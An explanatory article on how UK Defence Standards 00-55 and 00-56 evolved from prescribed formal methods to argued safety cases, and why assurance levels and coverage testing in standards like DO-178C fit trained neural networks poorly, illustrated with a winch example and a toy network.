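# Clearing machine-learned software under UK Defence Standards 00-55 and 00-56

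## The two standards and what it means to clear software

Defence Standards 00-55 and 00-56 set out the safety evidence that the UK Ministry of Defence requires from its equipment suppliers. (Recent issues are numbered 00-055 and 00-056.) 00-56 covers the safety of a whole system, such as a warship or an air traffic control centre, including its crew and procedures. 00-55 covers the software and programmable electronics inside it. Both standards specify what the supplier has to show, but mostly let the supplier choose how to show it. That freedom matters for software whose behaviour comes from training on data, because the established methods for developing safe software assume that a person wrote the rules the software follows.

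Clearing software means accepting that a system containing it may enter use within stated limits. A named person in the Ministry gives that acceptance, and in doing so accepts a risk of death or injury. The acceptance covers a specific use in a specific environment, so the same program may pass on one vehicle and fail on another.

### How a standard binds a supplier

A Defence Standard is a document that the Ministry of Defence publishes for use in its own contracts. According to the Ministry's *UK Defence Standardization* page, the office that maintains the collection is part of the Ministry's engineering group. A standard does not bind a company until a contract names it, which makes it a term of that contract. *Contracting for Safety and Environmentally Sound Products, Systems or Services* (2023), a procedure for the Ministry's buyers, makes 00-56 compulsory and adds 00-55 where it applies.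 Regulators can also refer to the standards. For example, *RA5013 Issue 2*, a military air regulation, requires a design organisation to write its safety management plan to 00-56.

Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), has two parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, and Part 2 contains guidance on meeting them.

Few contracts apply all of Part 1. Before inviting bids, the Ministry tailors it by deciding, clause by clause, what the project needs. A contract for a service with no design work, for instance, can drop the engineering clauses. Each bidder then states in a matrix, with reasons, whether it will meet each clause in full, in full by another route, in part or not at all. The agreed matrix becomes part of the contract, and any later departure needs the Ministry's consent. Bidders can propose tailoring, but only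 the Ministry can approve it. In the 2023 revision, the Ministry changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to remove commercial ambiguity.

A company that meets every clause of the standards still has duties under UK health and safety legislation, and it cannot claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution. A civil certificate is not enough to show that a product is safe for military use either. The Ministry of Defence warns its buyers that a product built to an international standard may still be unsafe in military use, because the operating conditions may differ or because fitting it into a military system may require design changes.

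The issues in force are Part 1 Issue 8 and Part 2 Issue 6 of 00-56, both dated 14 October 2023, and Part 1 Issue 5 of 00-55, dated 28 July 2021. Standards catalogues still listed the Ministry of Defence's Issue 8 as the current edition in January 2026. In June 2026 they listed the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021) as current as well. The Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions that came out in February, also works from Issue 5 of 00-55. (Its reference to Annex D of 00-56 Part 2 is out of date. The material on integrity is now in Annex L, and Annex D is a template for a commander's summary.)

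### A winch, a hand and a lifeboat

A winch, the example used in Part 2 of 00-56, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A *hazard* is an item, event, activity or situation with the potential to cause harm. The turning drum of a winch is a hazard because it can trap a hand. *Risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and *risk to life* is the part that concerns death and injury to people. 00-56 is about risk to life, such as when a winch jams halfway through lowering a crowded lifeboat. It is not about a winch that jams in an empty store and burns out its motor, which only costs money.

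A supplier must reduce such a risk until it is *ALARP*, as low as reasonably practicable. This legal test weighs the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The Ministry follows the guidance of the Health and Safety Executive, the civil regulator, which divides risks into three bands. If a risk is intolerable, someone has to reduce it whatever the cost. If it is tolerable, the supplier applies good practice and adds further measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If it is already broadly acceptable, following up-to-date codes and standards can be enough. A steel guard around the drum is cheap and keeps fingers out, so ALARP requires it. Redesigning the ship to do without a winch is probably not reasonably practicable, but the supplier must still consider it first, because 00-56 prefers eliminating the hazard to engineering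 controls like the guard, and prefers those to warnings, gloves and monitoring.

A *safety case* puts all this into an argument. The Ministry of Defence wants it to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", to rest on evidence, and to show that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the lifeboat, the top claim might be that the crew can launch it safely in a specified sea state. Claims about each hazard would support the top claim, and the evidence for them would be the load tests, the drawings of the guard and the records of launching drills. The winch maker may not be able to write a safety case, because it does not know whether its product will lower lifeboats or haul stores. It then supplies a summary of load limits, failure modes and known hazards, and the company that assembles the whole system builds the case.

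Now suppose a program controls the winch and stops the drum whenever the guard is open. The program is a *programmable element*, the Ministry's term for anything implemented in software or customisable hardware, such as a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose logic the designer sets after manufacture). If the analysis under 00-56 finds that the program could contribute to a hazard or weaken a protection against one, 00-55 applies to it. If the program could not credibly do either of these or hamper recovery, and the Ministry agrees, the supplier needs to do nothing more under 00-55.

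A camera and a neural network could replace the guard switch. The network, trained on thousands of pictures, would stop the drum when it detects a hand. It is a *learned component*, a programmable element whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. The Ministry of Defence's AI policy, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, describes AI as a whole in similar terms, as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them.

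### Why software has no failure rate of its own

A mechanical switch wears out. By testing enough of them, the maker can publish a failure rate, which an engineer can then use in a calculation for the whole winch. 00-56 accepts this kind of evidence for hardware. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of a mistake in the requirements or the code, and it fails every time the conditions that expose the mistake occur. Engineers call this *systematic* failure, as opposed to random failure.

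Redundancy protects against random hardware failures, but not against errors copied along with a program. If a switch sticks once in a thousand operations, two such switches, either of which can stop the drum, will both stick about once in a million operations, provided they fail independently. If a program mishandles one situation in a thousand, running a second copy on another processor leaves the chance of failure at one in a thousand, because both copies mishandle the same inputs. The guidance in 00-56 therefore calls for evidence that elements sharing a safety duty fail independently.

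A program can have a probability of failure, but the chance comes from how often the conditions that trigger a failure occur. If the winch is moved from a sheltered harbour to an icy deck where the crew wear bulky gloves, the camera's error rate may change a great deal even though the software is the same. An error rate measured in one setting is therefore evidence about that setting and may not hold in another.

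Testing alone is not enough. According to the Ministry of Defence's munitions code, a test can reveal a bug under the inputs and configuration that the tester chose, but most programs are too complex to test completely. A steel guard can protect a hand whatever the program does, so the code overstates its case when it calls a rigorous development process the only viable way to mitigate hazards that bugs produce. But where the system depends on the program itself, most software standards also regulate how people build it.

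They do so through *assurance levels*, grades that set how rigorous development must be, based on the harm a failure could cause. In DO-178C, the civil standard for airborne software, the levels run from A to E. Flight-control code whose failure could destroy the aircraft is Level A, which has the strictest review and testing requirements, while software whose failure has no effect on safety is Level E. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, has four safety integrity levels, which depend on how much risk the function must remove. In ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, the level also depends on whether a driver could control the situation.

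An integrity level therefore records the care that went into the work, not how often the product fails. The Ministry of Defence states in Part 2 of 00-56 that hazards and failure modes are observable but integrity generally is not, because it is a property of how people designed, built and maintained the product.

### One requirement written two ways

Standards can regulate software by naming the work or by naming the result. Here is a requirement for the winch program, invented for the purpose, in its *prescriptive* form:

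> The contractor shall write the stop program in an approved subset of C, and shall test every branch of the code in both directions.

And here it is in its *goal-based* form:

> The contractor shall show that the program stops the drum before a hand can reach it, with confidence in proportion to the harm a failure could cause.

An inspector can check the first against the source code and the test log in an afternoon, and two inspectors will nearly always agree, but their check establishes only that the supplier did the work. The second directly addresses what the sailor at the winch cares about, and it applies equally to hand-written code, a trained network or a mechanical interlock. But someone has to decide whether the supplier has shown it, including how much testing is enough, in what light and with which gloves. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, already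 treated writing a goal-based software standard as a challenge when an earlier revision of 00-56 took that direction.

### Who argues, who checks and who accepts

Because so much rests on judgement, the two standards depend heavily on who does the judging.

The contractor makes the safety argument. It agrees a safety management plan with the Ministry before any safety work starts, keeps a log of hazards and assembles the safety case. The evidence has to be diverse, so that one bad test does not invalidate the whole argument, and the engineering work has to be capable of revealing *counter-evidence*, results that could refute a safety claim. The Ministry normally sees only a report that summarises the case. If it wants the full case, for example to hand support of the equipment to another company, it has to write that into the contract.

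More than one party checks the work. A contractor safety auditor, whom the contractor appoints from outside the teams under audit, checks whether the work followed the plan. An independent safety auditor, whom the Ministry appoints, can also assess whether the plan itself was adequate. Part 1 requires only that the contractor give this second auditor reasonable access "if one is appointed", although the guidance in Part 2 treats independent audit as a Ministry requirement. For munitions, the Ministry of Defence also expects software safety specialists who are independent of the designer to evaluate the programmable elements. They check that the supplier has identified the software that contributes to hazards, that the rigour of development matches the severity of those hazards, and that the evidence is sufficient.

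Only the *accountable person*, a named individual with the authority to make executive decisions about safety, can judge that a risk is tolerable and ALARP and accept it. A system usually has more than one accountable person over its life. One is accountable for buying it. Another is accountable for operating it, and draws on the first one's safety case but may add a further case where the actual use differs. In military aviation, the accountable person is an aviation duty holder or an accountable manager for military flying. The officer in charge on the day receives a short command summary with the assumptions and limits for safe use. For the camera on the winch, one limit might be no use after dark.

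In principle, this arrangement has room for a learned component. 00-56 imposes no scheme of assurance levels. The Ministry of Defence concedes in Part 1 that with machine learning it may be impossible to trace a requirement through to the software that implements it, and asks the contractor for an alternative argument. But under 00-55, the preferred way to comply is through an *open standard*, a civil or foreign standard such as DO-178C or IEC 61508, and these have their own assurance levels. A supplier who wants to comply another way has to propose and justify it, and the accountable person has to find the resulting case good enough to stake lives on. This leaves the question of whether an argued case can clear a learned component where a scheme of assurance levels would not.

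## From prescribed methods to argued safety cases

The Ministry of Defence issued both standards in interim form on 5 April 1991. Standard 00-55 prescribed how suppliers had to write safety-critical software, and 00-56 prescribed how to decide which software was safety-critical. The Ministry dropped most of these requirements in 2004 and 2005, went about nine years without a current software standard, and then reintroduced one in a different form.

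| Date | 00-55 (software) | 00-56 (system safety) |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Interim issue, requiring formal specification and proof | Interim issue, on hazard analysis and classification |
| December 1996 | | Issue 2, with integrity levels |
| August 1997 | Issue 2, still requiring formal methods | |
| December 2004 | | Interim Issue 3, requiring an argued safety case |
| April 2005 | Obsolete | |
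| June 2007 | | Issue 4, a clearer text of Issue 3 |
| 2014 | Draft of Interim Issue 3, relying on open standards | |
| By 2015 | | Issue 5 |
| February 2017 | | Issue 7 |

### Proof as a contract requirement

In 1986 a report by ACARD, a government advisory council on research, raised concern about software in safety-critical equipment. Geary (1991), in *Safety Management*, traces the Ministry's work on 00-55 back to that report. The draft that the Ministry circulated in May 1989 required suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally. A formal specification states in mathematical notation what a program must do. Formal verification proves that the code meets the specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For the program that stops a winch drum, the specification might be that the motor command is zero whenever the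 guard is open. The proof would have to cover every path through the code that sets the motor command.

Several defence companies tried to persuade the Ministry to withdraw the draft, as Jones and Thomas recount in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), but the Ministry kept its requirement for formal methods. Their account of other projects helps explain the resistance. Customers had to pay for a lot of work before they saw any benefit, few engineers knew the mathematics, and there were hardly any tools. They also recall a meeting at National Air Traffic Services, which runs UK air traffic control, where someone objected to giving the civil regulator formal proofs for a new system because the regulator might then always expect them. Jones and Thomas are not neutral, since both think high-quality software needs formal methods and Thomas co-founded Praxis, a company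 that built its business on them. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, a paper on the dispute, describes 00-55 as a forum for the fears and aspirations of the whole field.

A rule for safety-critical software also needs a way to identify such software, and 00-56 was originally written to provide one. According to Geary, the Ministry found few existing standards for hazard analysis outside heavy construction, nuclear power and chemicals, so it started from a large contractor's own procedures and tried out the draft on live projects. The first draft classified hazards too simply. The 1991 version refined the classification and also allowed a project to weigh a hazard from the equipment against a greater one from the enemy. Civil systems usually "fail safe" by stopping or handing over to a person, but if the gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles stops, the ship and its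 crew may be lost.

### What the SHOLIS project found

The Ministry made interim 00-55 mandatory for SHOLIS, a system that supports helicopter landings on naval ships. Praxis wrote the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and the code in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues report about 150 proofs, filling 500 pages, at the level of the Z documents, and about 9,000 verification conditions for the code.

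A verification condition is a logical statement that a tool derives from the code and the properties its author claims for it. Suppose a procedure subtracts 5 from a speed demand, its author claims that the result is never negative, and the rest of the program guarantees that the demand is at least 5. The tool generates the statement "if the demand is at least 5, then the demand minus 5 is at least 0". If the engineers prove all these statements, they know that the code has the claimed properties.

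*Fault Breakdown*, a University of Texas web page, gives the share of faults found in each phase of the project and the share of effort spent on it. The last column here is the ratio of the two shares.

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof on the Z specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Detailed design, coding and informal test | 26.25 | 17 | 1.5 |
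| Integration test | 1.25 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Proof on the code | 5.25 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Unit test | 15.75 | 25 | 0.6 |

For the same effort, proof on the specification found about ten times as many faults as unit testing, which checks each small piece of code separately. *SHOLIS Analysis*, from the same university, reports that the proofs took less work than expected, but that testing found most of the bugs.

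The comparison somewhat favours the early phases, because a phase can only find faults that earlier phases have left behind, and the specification proofs came near the start. The figures also come from a single old project, by a company that specialised in the technique. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, points out that formal techniques have improved since. Most importantly for what followed, the figures count faults found during development and do not give the failure rate of the finished system. A proof also does not help if the specification is wrong, and Jones and Thomas mention numerous machine-checked proofs that failed to capture what the user wanted to establish.

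This requirement may have suited SHOLIS, but it would have ruled out a neural network trained to recognise hands in camera images, because nobody can specify in Z which arrays of pixels show a hand.

The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), Issue 2 of 00-55, kept formal methods and took several of its examples from SHOLIS. The title had changed from "safety-critical" to the broader "safety related", so the standard needed lighter requirements for less dangerous software. It used the four integrity levels, S1 to S4, from Issue 2 of 00-56, which the Ministry had published the previous December. The methods in 00-55 applied in full at S4, the level for functions whose failure could lead directly to a catastrophe. At lower levels, suppliers had more room to justify less demanding methods.

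### Why the Ministry stopped prescribing methods

By the late 1990s British safety regulators were moving away from detailed rules. Lord Robens's 1972 report on workplace safety and Lord Cullen's 1990 report on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster had both criticised such rules. In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) used these criticisms to argue for goal-based rules on software. Two of the four worked for the civil aviation regulator and two for Adelard, a safety consultancy.

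If the rules list the steps a company must take, the company has done its duty once it has taken them. If an accident happens anyway, people blame the rules and whoever wrote them, even though the law makes the company responsible. The Ministry was particularly exposed to such blame because it wrote the rules, bought the equipment and employed many of the people it could hurt.

Rules also go out of date. They describe the best practice at the time they were written, and can later prevent a company from using something better. Penny and colleagues argue that when a technology is new, the innovator knows more than the regulator about how to make it safe.

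Off-the-shelf products were a more immediate problem. A supplier that buys a commercial operating system cannot go back and develop it from a formal specification, and the vendor may not hand over its records. The Ministry had a policy paper on such software by 1999, but no detailed guidance on applying it. When the goal-based 00-56 appeared, Hamilton said that systems with off-the-shelf components would gain the most flexibility.

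There was also little evidence that the prescribed methods delivered a particular failure rate. Under IEC 61508, the industrial standard, software at the highest integrity level that controls something continuously may fail at most once in 100 million hours (about 11,400 years). According to Penny and colleagues, testing can convincingly show a mean time before failure of only up to about 100,000 hours (about 11 years). The required figure is a thousand times higher, so a developer who follows every step recommended for the highest level cannot test whether those steps achieved it.

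*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, the report of a 2014 workshop, makes a similar criticism of standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. It argues that anyone who accepts software because it conforms to a standard, without knowing whether the standard works, is running an experiment and will learn the result only once the system is in use. This is a good reason to distrust prescribed methods but a weak reason to prefer argued safety cases, because a supplier who argues for one failure in 100 million hours is just as short of test data.

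Penny and colleagues acknowledged that parts of 00-55 and 00-56 were already goal-based by 2001, and that some contractors had struggled for years to write reasonable arguments or find convincing evidence for them. They also noted that safety specialists were scarce. Companies often brought them in to justify a system after others had designed it, when important data, such as operating hours, might be missing. Penny and colleagues expected the change of culture to take several years.

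### Eight helicopters in storage

In July 1995 the Ministry decided that eight of the 14 Chinook helicopters it was buying should have longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. These eight became the Chinook Mk3, intended for special forces. They were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998, according to *Ministry of Defence* (2004), a report on battlefield helicopters by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor.

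The new displays did not fit in the old cockpit. The Dutch air force flew Chinooks with fully digital cockpits, but the programme could not afford one, so it combined parts of the old analogue cockpit with new digital systems. The Ministry believed the result was similar enough to the Dutch avionics to base a safety case on the similarity. It wrote the contract on that assumption, without requiring anyone to analyse the avionics code and documentation to UK defence standards.

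By December 2001 the Ministry had accepted all eight helicopters from the contractor. They met the contract and in some respects exceeded it, but none could enter service. No other aircraft had this cockpit, so the argument from similarity failed, and nobody could show that the flight instruments met UK standards. The auditors found that the helicopters were limited to trial flights above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and in conditions where pilots could fly by looking outside instead of relying on the displays.

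Analysing the software at that stage was difficult. The UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) blames an ill-defined contract that prevented easy access to the source code. One of the main avionics contractors later offered some software data, but the auditors warned that analysis would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the old software did not suit the techniques. Similar work had already proved expensive in the nuclear industry. For the Sizewell B power station, the regulator required formal verification of about 100,000 lines of code that the American company Westinghouse had written without a formal specification. Jones and Thomas report that the work ran from 1989 to 1993, needed more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million.

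In 2004 the National Audit Office expected the Chinooks to need about another £127 million and to enter service no earlier than mid-2007. The Ministry began Fix to Field to make them operational, but cancelled it in March 2007 because it needed helicopters in Afghanistan sooner, and chose to convert them to the ordinary Mk2 standard instead. The National Audit Office's June 2008 report on the Mk3 alone, *Ministry of Defence*, put the total cost at about £422 million, excluding further spending on night equipment. Fix to Field would have cost £85 million more, but FlightGlobal reported that the auditors considered it well planned and affordable and criticised the Ministry for dropping it. The converted helicopters were due between mid-2009 and the end of 2010, more than seven years after the Ministry accepted them from the contractor.

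Both sides of the debate about prescription can cite the Chinook Mk3. The helicopters were in storage because nobody had followed a prescribed analysis, which suggests that the prescription had a purpose. But the Ministry also had a safety argument, that the cockpit was like the Dutch one, and it signed the contract without checking the argument's central premise. Neither kind of standard helps a buyer who has no right to see the evidence. A team that buys a trained model without access to its training data or test records could be in the same position.

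### What Issues 3 and 4 required

Interim Issue 3 of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004, replaced prescribed methods with a safety case that the supplier had to argue. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) notes that the Ministry of Defence declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 and expected 00-56 to provide guidance on software instead. Issue 4 of 00-56 followed on 1 June 2007 and, according to the Ministry, was meant to make the text clearer and remove the interim label.

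Clause 9.1 of Issue 4 defined the safety case in the words that 00-56 still uses. The old 00-55 had required suppliers to produce formal proofs, but clause 9.5 required them to demonstrate that the evidence they chose, whether proofs, tests or records, was sufficient to show that the system was safe. The argument had to be in proportion to the potential risk, the complexity of the system and "the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved". A supplier using an unfamiliar technology could therefore expect to argue more, but the clause did not rule the technology out.

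Clause 11.3.1 requires "compelling evidence" that the system meets each safety requirement, and objective evidence where possible. When a requirement is meant to reduce a risk, the amount and quality of evidence needed depend on how much the requirement reduces that risk. If a winch's guard switch makes injuries a thousand times less likely and a warning sign makes them half as likely, the switch needs much stronger evidence than the sign.

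Clause 11.3.2 required diverse evidence. Suppose a supplier tests the winch program in three campaigns on the same simulator. If the simulator makes the drum stop faster than it really does, all three give the same wrong answer. An analysis of the code and a trial on a real ship would be less likely to repeat the mistake. The supplier had to agree its plan for diverse evidence with the duty holder, the person in the Ministry responsible for managing the system's safety.

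Clause 13.6 required the contractor to keep analysing data from the system's use after delivery, for the length of the contract, and to investigate anything that might refute the safety case. The contractor could drop or replace a requirement of the standard only by showing that doing so would not harm the system's safety or the evidence for it.

Clause 10.8.2 of Issue 4 provides a procedure for judging evidence rather than a definition of "compelling". The supplier and the duty holder accept a risk when they agree that the evidence is sufficient. If they cannot agree, they negotiate with the help of an independent party whom both accept. This works for a dispute over one system but gives the next supplier no guidance on what to prepare.

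### When is the evidence enough?

*Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* (2009), a conference paper that shares its main title with the standard, treats sufficiency as one of the most subtle questions in building a safety argument. The paper offers a framework for assessing how much assurance a piece of evidence provides, and a vocabulary for discussing it.

The Ministry also commissioned practical guidance from the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, a research programme with a group at the University of York. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues describe the resulting Standard of Best Practice, whose first issue the group completed in August 2009. They name the Chinook Mk3 as one of the projects that had suffered from the lack of guidance under the goal-based standard, and say its team struggled to establish the safety of both the engine control software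 and the cockpit displays.

The guidance asks a software safety argument to cover four things. For the winch program, they might be:

- *Validity*: stopping the drum within a fifth of a second really is fast enough to save a hand.
- *Satisfaction*: the program does stop it in that time.
- *Traceability*: engineers can follow the requirement up to the hazard of a trapped hand and down to the lines of code that deal with it.
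- *Quality*: the code has no basic errors such as division by zero, and the version the engineers tested is the one they delivered.

Penny and colleagues had described almost the same four objectives in draft rules for civil air traffic software.

No safety argument will be complete. Menon and colleagues use the term *assurance deficit* for missing information that weakens confidence in a claim. The supplier judges how much the claim matters to safety and how much the missing information affects confidence in it, then places the deficit in one of three bands that resemble those for risk. The supplier can ignore a negligible deficit, but nothing can justify an intolerable one. For a deficit between the two, the supplier has to obtain more information unless the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. Menon and colleagues call the result ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable", by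 analogy with ALARP.

Suppose nobody has tested the winch program during a dip in the ship's power supply. The missing test hardly matters if a steel guard covers the drum at all times, but it may be intolerable if the program is the only thing that protects the crew. Menon and colleagues therefore provide five reusable argument patterns but do not declare any of them sufficient, since a pattern that works for one system may be too weak for another. They also advise suppliers to treat each deficit as a possible source of counter-evidence, because the program might fail the power-dip test if someone ran it.

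If a deficit remains and nobody has a way to reduce it, the project enters what the guidance calls containment. Managers can add work, repeat earlier steps or rely on protection elsewhere in the system. If none of these is good enough, they have to consider changing where and how the software will operate. The flight restrictions on the Chinook were similar, since they allowed pilots to fly only where they did not depend on the displays.

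The guidance makes the judgement more orderly, but someone still has to estimate how much the missing information would matter before placing a deficit in a band. Menon and colleagues think this estimate will often be more useful in words than in numbers. Penny and colleagues had run into a similar problem with their air traffic rules, which had five levels of evidence. They believed that an inexperienced contractor with a complex requirement should face closer scrutiny, but they could not find an acceptable way to write that into a regulation.

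The 2009 guidance omitted instructions on how to develop the software because they would have conflicted with the goal-based approach. It also left how to use civil standards such as DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, for a later update, although many suppliers were already working to those standards and would have wanted that guidance first.

### The return of 00-55

Jolliffe reports that the expected guidance on software under 00-56 "proved elusive" despite several attempts. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. These downloads are weak evidence of demand for a new standard, because engineers who maintained older systems still needed the 1997 text. But Jolliffe also gives another reason for a new standard, which is that the Ministry needs clarity and consistency when it buys safety-related software. Ministry teams have to assess unfamiliar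 forms of argument when each supplier can choose its own.

In June 2014 the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional group, announced a seminar on a draft of Interim Issue 3 of 00-55. Parsons (2014), in *SCSC Event*, described the Ministry of Defence as "resurrecting" the standard. It now covered all programmable elements, not only software, and did not bring back compulsory formal methods. Jones and Thomas note that it recommended open standards such as DO-178, IEC 61508 and DO-254, which covers airborne electronic hardware. The re-issued standard stated that these standards might fall short in military conditions, the effect of which was called the *Military Delta*. The Ministry allowed suppliers to fill the gap with requirements from other standards.

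This compromise kept 00-55 goal-based, because suppliers could still propose another route. But the Ministry had concluded that goals alone were not enough, and that buyers and suppliers needed a familiar starting point. The open standards provided one, and reintroduced the assurance levels that the Ministry had removed from its own standards ten years earlier.

A regulator can also turn a recommended route into the only practical one. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates UK military flying, replaced 00-56 Issue 4 with the new 00-55 in its design requirements for aircraft software. *Review and amendment of Part 13 Sections 1.7 and 1.8* (MAA, 2015) records that one respondent to the consultation complained that the new text named only DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, although 00-55 allowed any open standard. The respondent feared that DO-178C would become the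 only option in practice. The MAA agreed that 00-55 allowed others, but replied that it had assessed only DO-178C as providing the assurance that airworthiness required. Anyone who wanted to use something else could apply through a separate procedure.

The MAA wanted a full audit trail of how a supplier had developed its hardware. Another respondent raised the old problem that this would often be impossible to obtain for an off-the-shelf chip. The MAA replied that project teams would have to mitigate the missing evidence like any other gap.

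Between 2005 and 2014, the Ministry had no current software standard and 00-56 prescribed no methods. A supplier of a learned component would have had the most freedom in those years, but very little help in persuading anyone that the component was safe. Since then, suppliers have had to start with an open standard written for conventional software or justify starting somewhere else.

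## Why assurance levels fit trained models badly

DO-178C, which the MAA singled out in 2015, turns an assurance level into a list of objectives for the developer. Much of the work of meeting them is showing that every line of code traces to a written requirement. A trained network has few lines of code, and nearly everything it does depends on numbers set by training rather than written by a developer.

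### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft and the people aboard if the software failed. The worst outcome determines the assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. Some objectives require independence, which means that someone other than the author has to check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
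|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slightly smaller safety margin or more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the winch from the earlier examples is a rescue hoist on a helicopter, and only its program keeps the drum from trapping a crew member's hand. A failure could cause a serious injury, so the program would probably be Level B. If a steel guard covers the drum and the program is a backup, the same code might be Level D.

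The developer starts from high-level requirements, for example that the drum stops within a fifth of a second of the guard opening. From these, the developer derives low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly. One might be to read the guard switch every 10 milliseconds and set the motor command to zero after two "open" readings in a row. The developer records links, called traces, from each requirement down to the code and tests, and back up. Reviewers check that the low-level requirements are accurate and consistent, and that the code implements them.

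The developer then writes tests from the requirements, runs them and measures which parts of the code they exercised, known as *structural coverage*. At Level C, the tests have to run every statement. At Level B, they also have to make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if the drum stops when the guard is open or when someone presses the emergency button, the tests must show that either condition alone stops it.

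Coverage helps find code that should not be there. Suppose a programmer left in an override that lets maintenance staff run the drum with the guard open. The override isn't in the requirements, so no test based on them triggers it, and the coverage tool reports that its lines never ran. Someone then has to delete or explain them.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points out that the whole method assumes engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before the system enters use. It also finds that software that keeps adapting in flight fits this assumption badly. A network whose weights stay frozen after training is an easier case, because the same picture always produces the same answer. But its developers still lack a full specification of the right answer for every picture.

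### Recommended techniques in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 lists techniques for each stage of software development. At each of the four integrity levels, a technique is highly recommended, recommended, unrated or not recommended. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement.

In the 2010 edition, the table on software architecture lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as unrated at level 1 and not recommended at levels 2 to 4. The entry is about software that works out how to respond to faults while the system is running, such as a controller that diagnoses a broken sensor and chooses new settings for itself. It does not ban machine learning, because a network that recognises hands does a different job, and even "not recommended" allows a justified exception.

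A developer can apply coding standards and design reviews to the program that runs a neural network, but they reveal little about the training that gives the network its behaviour. The Institution of Engineering and Technology published *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) as guidance to go alongside IEC 61508. It says that the methods for building AI are very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, and that suppliers will have to close the gap with alternative safety arguments. The UK's enforcing authorities normally look for conformity with standards when a technology is well established, but they accept an argument from first principles where no standard exists. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory funded the Institution's guidance, but the guidance does not represent Ministry policy.

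### Where a trained network breaks the chain

If a camera and a neural network replace the guard switch, the developer can still write the high-level requirement that the drum must stop within a fifth of a second when a hand comes within 30 centimetres of it. The low-level requirements are harder to write because they would have to define a hand in terms of pixels, as would a specification in Z.

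*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses runways to illustrate the same problem. No text or conventional model can cover every way a runway might look across different sensors, weather and light. Developers therefore collect millions of images in the hope that the data will complete the requirements. They then have to describe the conditions in which the network will operate, its *operational design domain* (ODD), and show that the images represent those conditions well enough.

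Tracing code to requirements also fails. In a conventional program, an engineer can point to a line and name the requirement behind it. A network's code only multiplies, adds and applies a few simple functions, and it would look much the same if the network recognised runways instead of hands. What the network recognises depends on its weights, which a training algorithm adjusted together to reduce the error on the examples. A single weight may affect the response to gloves, shadows and ropes. The Ministry concedes in JSP 936 that developers often lose traceability at this level.

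Training can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. If most of the crew in the training pictures wore orange jackets, the network might learn to react to orange sleeves and miss a bare arm. Vidot and colleagues warn that the usual development activities cannot measure or prevent such behaviour. Structural coverage works poorly for neural networks, although it is meant to help expose unintended functions in conventional code.

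### Full coverage with two tests

This network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Its inputs are sensor readings between 0 and 1, one for the warmth of an object and one for its closeness to the drum. It should stop the drum when something warm is close. Suppose training has produced the following formulas, in which "max(0, …)" turns any negative result into zero:

- Unit 1 = max(0, warmth + closeness − 1)
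- Unit 2 = max(0, warmth − closeness)
- Unit 3 = max(0, warmth + closeness − 1.6)
- Score = unit 1 − unit 2 − 3 × unit 3 − 0.2

The program loops through the three units, and the loop contains one decision, which keeps a unit's sum if it is positive and otherwise uses zero. A second decision, after the loop, stops the drum if the score is positive and otherwise lets it turn. The developer runs two tests, and both give the right result. The last row of the table shows a situation the developer did not test.

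| | Warmth | Closeness | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Drum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Stops |
| Test 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | Turns |
| Untested | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Turns |

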